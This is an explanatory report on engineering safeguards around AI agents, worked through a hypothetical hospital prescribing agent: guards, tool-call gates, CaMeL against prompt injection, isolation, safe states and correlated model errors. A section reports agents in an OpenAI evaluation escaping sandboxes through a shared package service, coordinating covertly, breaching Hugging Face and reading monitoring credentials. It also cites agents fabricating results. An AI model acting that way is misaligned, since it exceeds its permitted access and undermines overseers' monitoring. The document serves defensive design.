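| Several specialised backups | A detector recognises the current conditions and selects a suitable backup | Strong protection, with fewer false alarms, if the detector is right |

The arrangements become more elaborate down the table, but not steadily stronger. An action guard that shares the AI's picture of the situation gives less assurance than a simple backup. Only the four arrangements with a backup give strong assurance, and only for what the backup can detect and handle.

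For the geofenced aircraft, that may be everything. For a car, the obvious backup is automatic emergency braking, which the US will require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but did not help with sideways collisions at intersections. They also cite an American study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. A backup may not need to recognise all 37, because in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve, but engineers would still have to show that the backup always makes the right choice in time.

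### Three layers in a nuclear plant

A nuclear power plant usually has three layers of control. The operational control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. If the plant starts to drift, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe limits while it continues to generate power. If the plant still exceeds a safety limit, a shutdown system starts shutting it down.

Engineers build all three systems with care, but only the shutdown system guarantees the safety target. They still want the limitation system because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive. They therefore need to show only that the limitation system will make emergency shutdowns rare.

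That division of labour suits AI well. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a self-driving car whose main system detects a cardboard box ahead and plans to drive over it. The emergency backup can't identify the object, so it brakes hard at the last moment. A middle layer with its own AI could detect a possible obstruction earlier and change lanes. Nobody could give strong assurance for that layer, but if it failed, the emergency backup would still stop the car.

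The layers have to be compatible. If the main system plans a safe manoeuvre that the backup mistakes for an imminent crash, the backup will brake, and a car behind may hit the vehicle. The main system must therefore sometimes choose a worse route or manoeuvre to avoid triggering the backup.

### Guards for narrow conditions

A backup that has to work everywhere will often be too crude. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions called a micro-ODD (ODD stands for operational design domain). One example is "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". A car's backup for heavy traffic might use forward radar and emergency braking. Its backup for open highways might use cameras and non-AI image processing to look further ahead and slow the car gently.

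A detector has to select the right backup. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task is fairly simple and that the detector might do it without AI. They may be right, but the whole safety argument now depends on the detector. If it mistakes a city street for a highway, it switches off the backup that the car needs.

Specialised guards would be easier to build for the hospital. The dose checker could have separate limits for patients with kidney failure, patients over 80 and everyone else, and use fields in the patient's record to choose the right one. If a kidney result was missing, it could apply the strictest limit.

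### Guardrails inside the model

A guardrail trained or prompted into a language model is even less independent than an action guard that relies on the AI's interpretation of the situation, because the same network makes that interpretation, chooses the action and applies the rule.

For example, the hospital might instruct its model never to prescribe penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. If the model misreads a note and concludes that the patient has no allergies, it can follow the instruction exactly and still prescribe penicillin. A conventional program that checks the patient's coded allergy list for penicillin wouldn't be affected by that misreading.

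*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules written in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. Such rules help guide a model, but they don't guarantee that it will follow them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested an agent on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent had the airline's written policy in its prompt, yet 66.3% of its calls that would change a record broke that policy, or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of one rule about asking the customer to confirm. The agent used a fairly small model. A stronger one would probably do better, but the prompt alone still wouldn't guarantee compliance.

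Bloomfield and Rushby accept that internal guardrails can help, but say that nobody can assure the benefit. They also fear that better models will lead to less dependable applications, because people who trust the model will remove the external checks. They ask suppliers to provide ways for customers to attach their own guards.

### Outputs that software can check

If a reliable tool proves that a program meets its specification, it doesn't matter how a language model arrived at the program. When the proof fails, the tool can often produce a counterexample, which the system returns to the model with a request to try again.

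Checking a program against a specification works only as well as the specification. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both. Tests also cover only the cases somebody thought of, whereas a proof covers every case the specification describes.

A simulator can check plans and physical designs in the same way. Decisions are harder to check, but Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking the system for an explanation that software can compare with a policy. A lender's system might report that it would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. If the policy sets no such income requirement, the checker rejects the decision. They caution that a system can manipulate such explanations.

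General knowledge can also be a check, though a risky one. In another of their examples, a car on a freeway reports a bicycle that is really a picture painted on the back of a truck. A second layer of software overrides the report because it contains the rule that freeways don't allow bicycles. The same rule would also make it override a correct report of someone cycling on the freeway.

### Fixed rules for tool calls

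An agent's tool calls are easier to check than its prose because each call names an action and its details in a set format. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) presents four small programs, called gates, that use no AI and check tool calls in the airline tasks of τ²-bench. One gate reads the booking before a cancellation and blocks the call if the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken make the booking ineligible.

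Without gates, 78% of a cheap model's failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. In one task, a customer lied to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts because the gate checked the booking instead of relying on what the customer said. Agents without gates handled it correctly at most once in 16.

The gates varied greatly in quality. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but a gate for baggage changes was right only 2 times out of 42. Blocking a bad action also didn't guarantee that the agent would find a good one. In one task, the same gate kept blocking the agent until it failed.

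Reddy and colleagues let the call go ahead if a gate crashes, a choice that a safety engineer would question. This keeps a benchmark running, but the hospital should block the call and send the prescription to a doctor.

Writing gates by hand is slow, so Yu and colleagues had a language model turn the written policy into rules, which ordinary software then enforced. Many of the model's rules were unusable. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the lookups needed to authenticate anyone, so no conversation could start. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for a shop. The researchers also replayed the rules on recorded conversations, and in a trial domain they found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls in successful runs.

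With the finished rules, the airline agent's violations fell from 234 of 353 record-changing calls to 3 of 116. Permitted calls fell only from 119 to 113, so the gate removed bad calls without suppressing many good ones. The gate did not depend on the agent's claims because it used only facts from tools and customers.

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. An email that summarises a public document may be harmless, but not if the agent has also read a confidential file. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called FORGE that records which inputs could have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks any message to an outsider that depends on both an untrusted document and sensitive data. Their guarantee holds only if the policy is right, the recorded facts are accurate, and every action passes through the monitor.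 *ToolGuardian* (2026) also notes that a deterministic check is not necessarily a correct one. The three assumptions are hard to meet, so the hospital should look for problems in each of them.

### CaMeL

A hospital agent that reads a referral letter may treat a sentence in the letter as an instruction. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, prevents this by separating the model that plans from the model that reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. In the hospital, CaMeL would take these steps.

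1. A planning model sees the doctor's request but not the letter. It writes a short program: fetch the letter, extract the current medicines, draft a prescription.
2. A quarantined model reads the letter and extracts the medicines. It can't use any tools.
3. Conventional software runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, fixed rules examine those labels and allow or refuse the call. For example, a rule might refuse any dose that came only from an outside letter.

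An instruction hidden in the letter can't add a step to the program, but it can still change a value, and so can an accidental misreading. If the quarantined model reads "5 mg" as "50 mg", CaMeL will pass the wrong dose to the next step, so the dose checker is still needed.

CaMeL's rules also apply to only one call at a time, so Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before it runs. This check can enforce rules that no single call can violate, such as "whoever opens an incident ticket must eventually resolve or escalate it". The hospital could use it to require that any plan to replace a medicine also stop the old one.

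### What guards do to task success

A guard that blocks everything is safe but useless, so its effect on legitimate work matters as much as what it stops. The figures below are the percentages of tasks that agents completed.

| Guard and test | Without guard | With guard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four gates, airline tasks, GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% | Reddy and colleagues |
| The same, repeated with new random seeds | 30.8% | 43.1% | Reddy and colleagues |
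| The same gates, GPT-5.2, not repeated | 61.2% | 71.6% | Reddy and colleagues |
| Other gates, eight shop tasks | 62.5% | 57.8% | Reddy and colleagues |
| FORGE, six selected airline and shop tasks | 58% | 98% | Yu and colleagues |
| Rules compiled from a policy, banking tasks without attacks | 79.2% | 70.8% | Yu and colleagues |
| CaMeL, its main published result | 84% | 77% | Yu and colleagues |

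Guards improved results where the tools would otherwise have carried out a forbidden action that spoiled the task. They didn't help in the shop, where the tools already rejected most forbidden requests. In the banking tests, the rules blocked some legitimate work. An agent could pay only accounts that the user had named or paid before, so it could not pay a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

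Several of these figures are weakly supported. The banking result comes from 16 tasks, and its loss of about 8 points could be due to chance. FORGE's gain comes from selected tasks, and selection can inflate a result. Reddy and colleagues' gates gained 30 points on eight chosen tasks but only 12 on all 50. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) also measured gates on τ²-bench and found no significant effect.

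How much performance is lost by using CaMeL depends heavily on the model. Yu and colleagues report losses of 3 to 32 points across six configurations. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a small model on 97 tasks without attacks, it completed 49. In 17 cases, both CaMeL and their extended version blocked the plan. They didn't run the tasks without a guard, so we don't know how many of the other failures CaMeL caused. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

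### The hospital's false alarms

The hospital's dose checker catches 990 of the 1,000 dangerous drafts a year. Suppose it also flags 2% of the sound ones. There are 999,000 sound drafts, so it raises about 20,000 false alarms:

990 / (990 + 19,980) = 0.047, or about 1 real alarm in 21

Staff would see about 57 alarms a day, and fewer than three would be real. A checker can correctly classify 98% of sound drafts and 99% of dangerous ones and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm.

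Improving the model makes the share of false alarms even higher. If the model wrote only 100 dangerous drafts a year, the checker would raise 99 real alarms and still about 20,000 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 200 would be real. Patients would be safer, but staff would have even more reason to ignore the checker.

Rushby calls false alarms a danger as well as a nuisance. If false alarms led the hospital's doctors to override just 1 in 10 of the real ones, 99 more dangerous drafts a year would reach the pharmacists, in addition to the 10 that the checker misses. The pharmacists would miss 1 in 10 of these 109, so about 11 dangerous prescriptions a year would reach patients instead of one.

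The hospital could copy the nuclear plant and use two layers of checks. The first would block any dose above an absolute maximum, and no doctor could override the block alone. The second would show the doctor a question when a dose was unusual but below that maximum, such as whether the patient's kidney result is recent. Separate limits for different groups of patients would also help, because a single limit flags many doses that are normal for some patients. If these changes reduced false alarms from 2% of sound drafts to 0.2%, about 1 alarm in 3 would be real.

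### What a dose checker cannot see

An outdated weight and an omitted medicine both escape the dose checker, and so do these drafts.

| Dangerous draft | Why the dose checker passes it | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong drug for the illness | The dose is normal for that drug | A pharmacist who reads the notes |
| A prescription for another patient with the same surname | The dose also suits the wrong patient | The doctor who made the request |
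| A drug the patient is allergic to | An allergy has nothing to do with the dose | Software that reads the coded allergy list |
| Two drugs that are dangerous together | Each dose is within its limit | A table of interactions |
| The same painkiller under two brand names | Each dose is within its limit | Software that adds up the ingredients |
| A dose too low to work | The checker tests only for overdoses | Minimum doses for each illness |
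| A course that should have ended | Each daily dose is normal | A compulsory stop date |

Suppose that 200 of the year's 1,000 dangerous drafts are of kinds the checker can't detect. It passes all 200 to the pharmacists, who miss 20. It passes 8 of the other 800, and the pharmacists miss about one of those. Roughly 21 dangerous prescriptions reach patients in a year. Nearly all of them are of kinds the checker can't detect, so a better dose checker would hardly change the total.

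Conventional software can cover five rows of the table, and small separate rules are easier to verify than one large program. But every rule raises some false alarms. If the dose checker and five new rules each independently flagged 2% of sound drafts, they would flag about 11% in total, or more than 300 drafts a day. Before letting a new rule block anything on a ward, the hospital should therefore run it on past prescriptions, as Yu and colleagues did with recorded conversations, and count how many sound prescriptions it would have blocked.

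## Limiting what a faulty model can damage

The checks around the hospital's model examine its draft prescriptions. If the hospital also lets the model edit patient notes, send messages and install software, a fault can do damage through any of these actions without producing a prescription for anyone to check. Engineers of critical systems limit such damage by deciding beforehand what a faulty component will be able to reach.

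### How aircraft keep faults apart

Traditionally, each flight function of an aircraft, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle, has its own computer. The functions share so little that faults rarely spread between them. But separate computers are heavy and expensive, so newer designs run several functions on one shared system. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, Rushby (1999) explains that a faulty function on such a system could overwrite another's memory, send wrong commands to its actuators, or take up so much computing time that the others can't run. According to Rushby, the Phobos 1 spacecraft was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

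Partitioning separates the functions again, in two ways. Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing the code, data or devices of another. Temporal partitioning prevents that software from affecting how quickly or often another partition gets service from a shared resource. Rushby's "Gold Standard" is that the shared system should keep faults from spreading between partitions as well as an ideal system in which each partition has its own processor and dedicated communication lines.

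Good partitioning saves a great deal of work because engineers can assure each part of the software on a shared computer to the level its own function requires. Without partitioning, a fault anywhere could disable the most critical function, so they would have to assure all the software to that function's level. The partitioning mechanism, however, becomes at least as critical as the most critical function it protects. Rushby therefore sees much advantage in simple mechanisms, and regrets that ordinary processors come with more complicated ones than partitioning needs.

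Partitioning doesn't help when the shared processor itself fails, and it doesn't stop a function from sending wrong data through a permitted channel. Separation can also cause problems. Rushby quotes an engineer's complaint that the autothrottle and autopilot constantly disrupted each other because nothing coordinated them.

### The same limits for an agent

For an agent, the equivalent of a memory boundary is mostly its permissions. The main principle is least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. The hospital could set these limits.

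| Limit | Rule for the hospital agent | Damage it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | Each draft runs under its own credential, valid for one patient and 15 minutes | A fault reaches one patient's record instead of all of them |
| Least privilege | The agent can read the record and submit a draft, but can't release drafts or edit allergies | The checker and pharmacist still have correct data |
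| Isolated network | The agent's computer connects only to the record system and the model supplier | Patient data has fewer ways out |
| Rate limit | At most 300 drafts an hour, with a separate queue for prescriptions doctors write themselves | An agent stuck in a loop can't delay urgent prescriptions |
| Spending limit | A daily budget for each ward's calls to the model | One ward's runaway agent can't use up the whole hospital's allowance |
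| Clean start | Each draft begins without any memory of the previous patient | One patient's details don't end up in another's prescription |

The last rule has to be stricter for a language model than for flight software. Rushby allows some registers to hold leftover values when flight software restarts, provided that engineers write the software to work correctly whatever those values are. Engineers can't build a language model that way, because anything in its input may affect its output.

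None of these limits stops the agent from submitting a draft with a tenfold overdose, because submitting drafts is what it is supposed to do, but they can limit how many bad drafts it submits. Suppose an overnight change of model makes every dose dangerous. The agent would write about 2,700 dangerous drafts in a day, and at the usual miss rates nearly three would reach patients, almost as many as the hospital tolerates in three years.

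Conventional software could stop the agent whenever the checker had blocked 20 of its last 50 drafts. The checker normally flags about 1 draft in 50, so this rule would hardly ever stop a healthy agent. It would stop the faulty one after about 20 drafts, or roughly eleven minutes, and the expected number of dangerous prescriptions reaching patients would fall to 0.02.

The rule limits the damage much less if the new model instead chooses wrong drugs at normal doses, because the checker passes those drafts. The hospital would have to count the pharmacists' rejections too. The count would reach 20 after about 22 drafts, and by then the pharmacists would have missed about two errors.

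### What counts as a safe state

A safe state is a condition the system can enter after a fault without causing the harm in question. A failed train reaches one by stopping, because the harm to avoid is a collision, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

Like the aircraft, an agent can put people in danger by stopping partway through a task. Suppose the hospital's agent has to replace one blood thinner with another. If it cancels the old one and stops before starting the new one, the patient has neither and may develop a clot. If it starts the new one first and stops before cancelling the old one, the patient has both and may bleed.

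The hospital should therefore define the safe state by what is true on the ward:

1. No half-finished change is live.
2. Prescriptions that a pharmacist has already released stay in force.
3. A named doctor knows what the agent has left undone.

Conventional software can meet the first condition by holding both halves of the change and applying them together or not at all. The third condition is necessary because the existing prescription may be the problem, as when a patient's kidneys begin to fail and the dose has to be reduced.

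Staging makes the first condition much easier to meet. A prescription passes from draft to release to dispensing to the patient. It is easy to withdraw as a draft, harder at each later step, and impossible once the patient has swallowed the tablet. The agent should only write the draft, and a person should take the later steps. An action that looks reversible may not be. If the agent wrongly cancels a medicine and staff restore it the next day, the record is correct again but the patient has still missed a day's doses.

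### Refuse, hand over, roll back or carry on

After a fault, the service has four ways to reach a safe state.

| Choice | When it suits | Hospital example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent has changed nothing yet, and the task can wait or go elsewhere | A request for chemotherapy, which is outside the permitted use | The patient waits if nobody picks up the request |
| Hand over | The task is urgent or needs judgement, and a competent person is free | An urgent antibiotic that the agent can't draft | The doctor starts without knowing what the agent did |
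| Roll back | The agent has made changes, but nobody has acted on them | A half-rewritten discharge list | It can't undo anything outside the computer |
| Reduced mode | The fault affects too many tasks for people to take over | An outage of the model | Staff may get used to weaker service |

The model shouldn't make this choice, because the fault may be in the model. Conventional software can make it from a few facts, such as whether any change is live, how urgent the order is and how long the agent has been silent. When the software hands a task to a doctor, it should show the log of what the agent did, because a summary by the agent could repeat the mistake that caused the handover.

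### When the model supplier has an outage

Even if the hospital keeps its drafts well separated, they all depend on one supplier, just as all the partitions on an aircraft computer depend on one processor. If the supplier's service stopped at nine in the morning, all drafting that relies on it would be interrupted.

Handing everything to doctors is the obvious response, but there aren't enough of them. The agent writes about 114 drafts in an average hour. If a doctor takes four minutes to write a prescription by hand, that is nearly eight doctors' full-time work. If only one draft in five is urgent, two doctors can cover the urgent ones. The hospital therefore needs a reduced mode, which might work like this:

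1. If the supplier hasn't answered any request for two minutes, the system declares an outage. The existing rule of alerting a doctor after 15 minutes would let nearly 30 requests pile up before the first alert.
2. Two doctors on a standing rota write the urgent prescriptions.
3. Medicines on a list that pharmacists have approved in advance continue for up to 24 hours past their review date.
4. Discharge lists and other work that can wait go into a visible queue.
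5. When the supplier returns, the system cancels the agent's old requests. Otherwise the agent would draft prescriptions that doctors had already written, and patients might get both.

The dose checker has to run on the hospital's own computers so that it can check doctors' prescriptions during the outage. Tired doctors may make more mistakes than the model, but even if they wrote a full day's 2,700 prescriptions and 1 in 200 were dangerous, the usual checks would let through an average of 0.01 dangerous prescriptions. Late or missing medicine is the greater danger, so the hospital should rehearse the switch to doctors and time it.

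Another supplier's model could also take over, but only if the hospital has already tested it on its own patients.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well models could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. This is the best-documented containment failure so far, because both OpenAI and outside investigators published long reports.

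OpenAI assumed that the agents could not access the internet or contact each other. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox.

But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. Agents used it to leave each other messages, and exploited previously unknown flaws in it to escape. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the testing organisation METR with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

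According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator access to a cluster of its computers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached accounts at other companies and parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says the agents didn't affect its customers' data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Its report shows that it had also been slow to understand earlier signs.

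| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The news didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that it needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made the package service unavailable | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it |
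| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, a day after testing resumed | None until an alert on 19 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In early July, staff removed a shared credential and blocked the known flaws, which was reasonable for an ordinary software incident. But they still assumed that a shared service could act as a security barrier.

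OpenAI has since removed that service from the sandboxes. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and OpenAI is building tools to stop every evaluation of a given kind at once. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its detection of this behaviour with hindsight. METR's investigation didn't cover the fixes, so the evidence for them comes from OpenAI itself.

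### Agents with no acceptable way to stop

The attack also shows why an agent needs a way to refuse a task. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. They made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

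OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken. The hospital should want its agent to do the same. If a kidney result is missing, "no draft possible" should be a normal outcome that the system records and sends to a doctor. If the system accepts only a finished prescription, the agent may invent the missing result.

But training can't replace containment. In OpenAI's later tests, the instructions and software it uses for customers made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If the same reduction had applied in July, about seven agents would have attacked instead of 700. Seven might still have been enough for the attack to succeed, because one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for all the others.

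The two reports differ on what drove the agents. OpenAI emphasises their search for solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Engineers don't need to settle the question to build containment, which should hold in either case.

### Isolation needs its own evidence

The sandboxes had failed Rushby's Gold Standard before any agent attacked anything. If each agent had used a separate package store, it couldn't have left messages for the others. The permissions OpenAI had given the agents were enough for them to set up the first message board without exploiting a flaw. METR understands that the package store wasn't explicitly designed to keep its users apart. It was a convenience for installing software, yet the safety of the whole evaluation depended on it.

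ARINC 653 is a standard for the software interface to partitions in aircraft. Rapita Systems, a company that tests aerospace software, quotes a warning that complying with the standard doesn't assure robust partitioning. Similarly, a product called a sandbox may not isolate anything that matters to a particular hospital.

Engineers therefore have to specify and verify isolation like any other safety requirement. For the hospital agent, the requirement might be that software running with the agent's credentials can change only a draft for the patient a doctor has named, and can connect only to the record system and the supplier. To verify this, engineers would first list everything that two drafts share, directly or through another service. The list would include logs, stored files and the patient notes, where one agent could leave text for another to read.

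They would then replace the agent with an ordinary test program, which needs no language model, and have it try to open another patient's record, reach an outside address and leave a message for the next draft. Every attempt should fail. Passing doesn't prove that the isolation is sound, because a capable agent may try things the testers didn't. Rushby notes that showing software has no unintended effects is generally much harder than showing that it does its job. The hospital gets better evidence from a boundary small enough for engineers to examine completely. For instance, a read-only copy of the approved software packages offers far less to attack than a package service with its own internet connection.

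The team that built the boundary shouldn't be the only one to test it, and the alarm that reports a breach shouldn't depend on anything inside the boundary. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to silence the alarm. The hospital should keep its alarm on a separate computer with separate passwords, controlled by people who don't run the agent.

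These tests also go out of date. OpenAI warns that gaps often appear when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks, and it plans to have its own models attack its boundaries continuously. If such a model finds a hole, that is excellent evidence that the boundary is faulty, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is sound, especially when the agent inside is more capable than the model doing the testing. OpenAI's case isn't isolated. METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The hospital should repeat its isolation tests after every change to the agent, the record system or the network, and keep the agent switched off until they pass.

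## Adding redundancy with other models and human reviewers

The hospital multiplies the miss rates of its dose checker and its pharmacists to show that it meets its target. This calculation is justified only if the two fail independently.

Redundancy means having more than one component do the same job, so that one can make up for another's failure. It helps only to the extent that the components fail on different cases. Engineers therefore want diversity, meaning components built differently, and look for common causes that could make several fail at once.

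### Why separate work doesn't give separate failures

Suppose two reviewers each miss 1 in 100 dangerous drafts and never speak to each other. If all dangerous drafts were equally hard to catch, both reviewers would miss the same draft 1 time in 10,000. But suppose 1 in 100 dangerous drafts is hard to catch, and each reviewer misses half of the hard ones and about 1 in 200 of the rest. Each reviewer still misses about 1 in 100 overall, but both now miss the same draft about 1 time in 400, 25 times as often. Nearly all the drafts they both miss are hard ones.

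Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than systems without them, but it is hard to show how much more reliable a particular system is. Two components that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million uses if their failures were independent. Confirming that by testing would take about 300 million uses without a joint failure, which is no easier than testing the whole system for the same rate. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high.

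Engineers can still gain modest confidence that failures are independent. They can also find signs of dependence, as the best-known experiment on the question did.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions written independently also fail independently.

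Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

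Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Drawing the programmers from two universities didn't prevent common faults, which appeared in versions from both. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several mistakes that others made too. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification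 was to blame, because they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. The study had claimed only that N-version programming could be less reliable than the multiplication predicts, not that it was useless. The students wrote short programs for one problem, and the result might not extend to others.

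### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Writing many versions of a program now takes little effort. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They made 69 attempts using different combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the attempts passed all 200 tests.

On a million cases, two or more of these versions failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected from independent failures. Using different programming languages didn't help much. Of the 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both versions failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

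Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three versions with majority voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions.

The paper calls this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, but one bad version inflates the average improvement. It failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of all the failures. Without it, a single version fails about 173 times on average, so most of the improvement comes from outvoting that one program. The groups that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, roughly as often as a single version with the circle mistake. Voting removed faults that only one version had, but not the circle mistake, which many versions shared.

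### How often language models make the same mistake

A hospital that adds a second language model as a reviewer wants to know how often both models will be wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

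Models from the same company shared more errors, but using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, adding a second model as a reviewer could become less useful as models improve, even though each reviewer would be more reliable.

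Later results point the same way:

| Study | What it compared | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | 15 models on legal questions | Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | Three models on 568 forecasting questions | Errors had an average correlation of 0.77 |
| Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* | 28 models that approved or rejected items in four tasks | Underlying correlation of about 0.6 between different families of open models |

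At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. But a vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The forecasting result is weaker evidence, because part of any forecasting error comes from events nobody could have predicted, and even forecasters who reason quite differently will share that part.

Multiple-choice questions can also exaggerate the problem, because models all tend to pick the same tempting wrong option. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were. The remaining agreement was much less alarming, generally between about 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible. But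 a hospital shouldn't subtract the effect of tempting answers, because a prescribing error harms the patient even if it is one that every model would make.

Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and estimated how many patterns two models' texts share by measuring how much better the texts compress together than separately. The pairs with the fewest shared patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most (0.086 against 0.167). How much the answers differed in meaning had almost no bearing on this agreement. The link between shared patterns and excess agreement is modest and was measured on existing models, so the hospital would do better to test candidate pairs on its own prescriptions.

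### A vote among three models

Suppose three models are each wrong 1% of the time and the system takes the majority's answer. If they fail independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003, or 0.03%

That is 34 times better than one model. Now suppose that a tenth of each model's failures are shared, so that in 0.1% of cases all three are wrong together. Each model also fails separately in 0.9% of cases:

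0.001 + 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ = 0.0012, or 0.12%

The gain has fallen from 34-fold to 8-fold, and most of the remaining errors are shared. Adding voters can't remove shared errors, so even a vote among a thousand models would be wrong in 0.1% of cases. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general version of this calculation, in which a shared failure can make each model more likely to be wrong without making all of them wrong.

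A tenth may be optimistic. Li and Hai describe shared errors by a correlation *ρ* between the models' underlying scores. If each model is right with probability *p*, a very large committee is still wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.99 and their measured correlation of about 0.6, the formula gives 0.13%. The same model gives 0.42% for a committee of three.

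| How three models share failures | Majority wrong | Improvement on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.03% | 34-fold |
| A tenth of failures shared | 0.12% | 8-fold |
| Underlying correlation of 0.6 | 0.42% | 2.4-fold |
| All failures shared | 1% | None |

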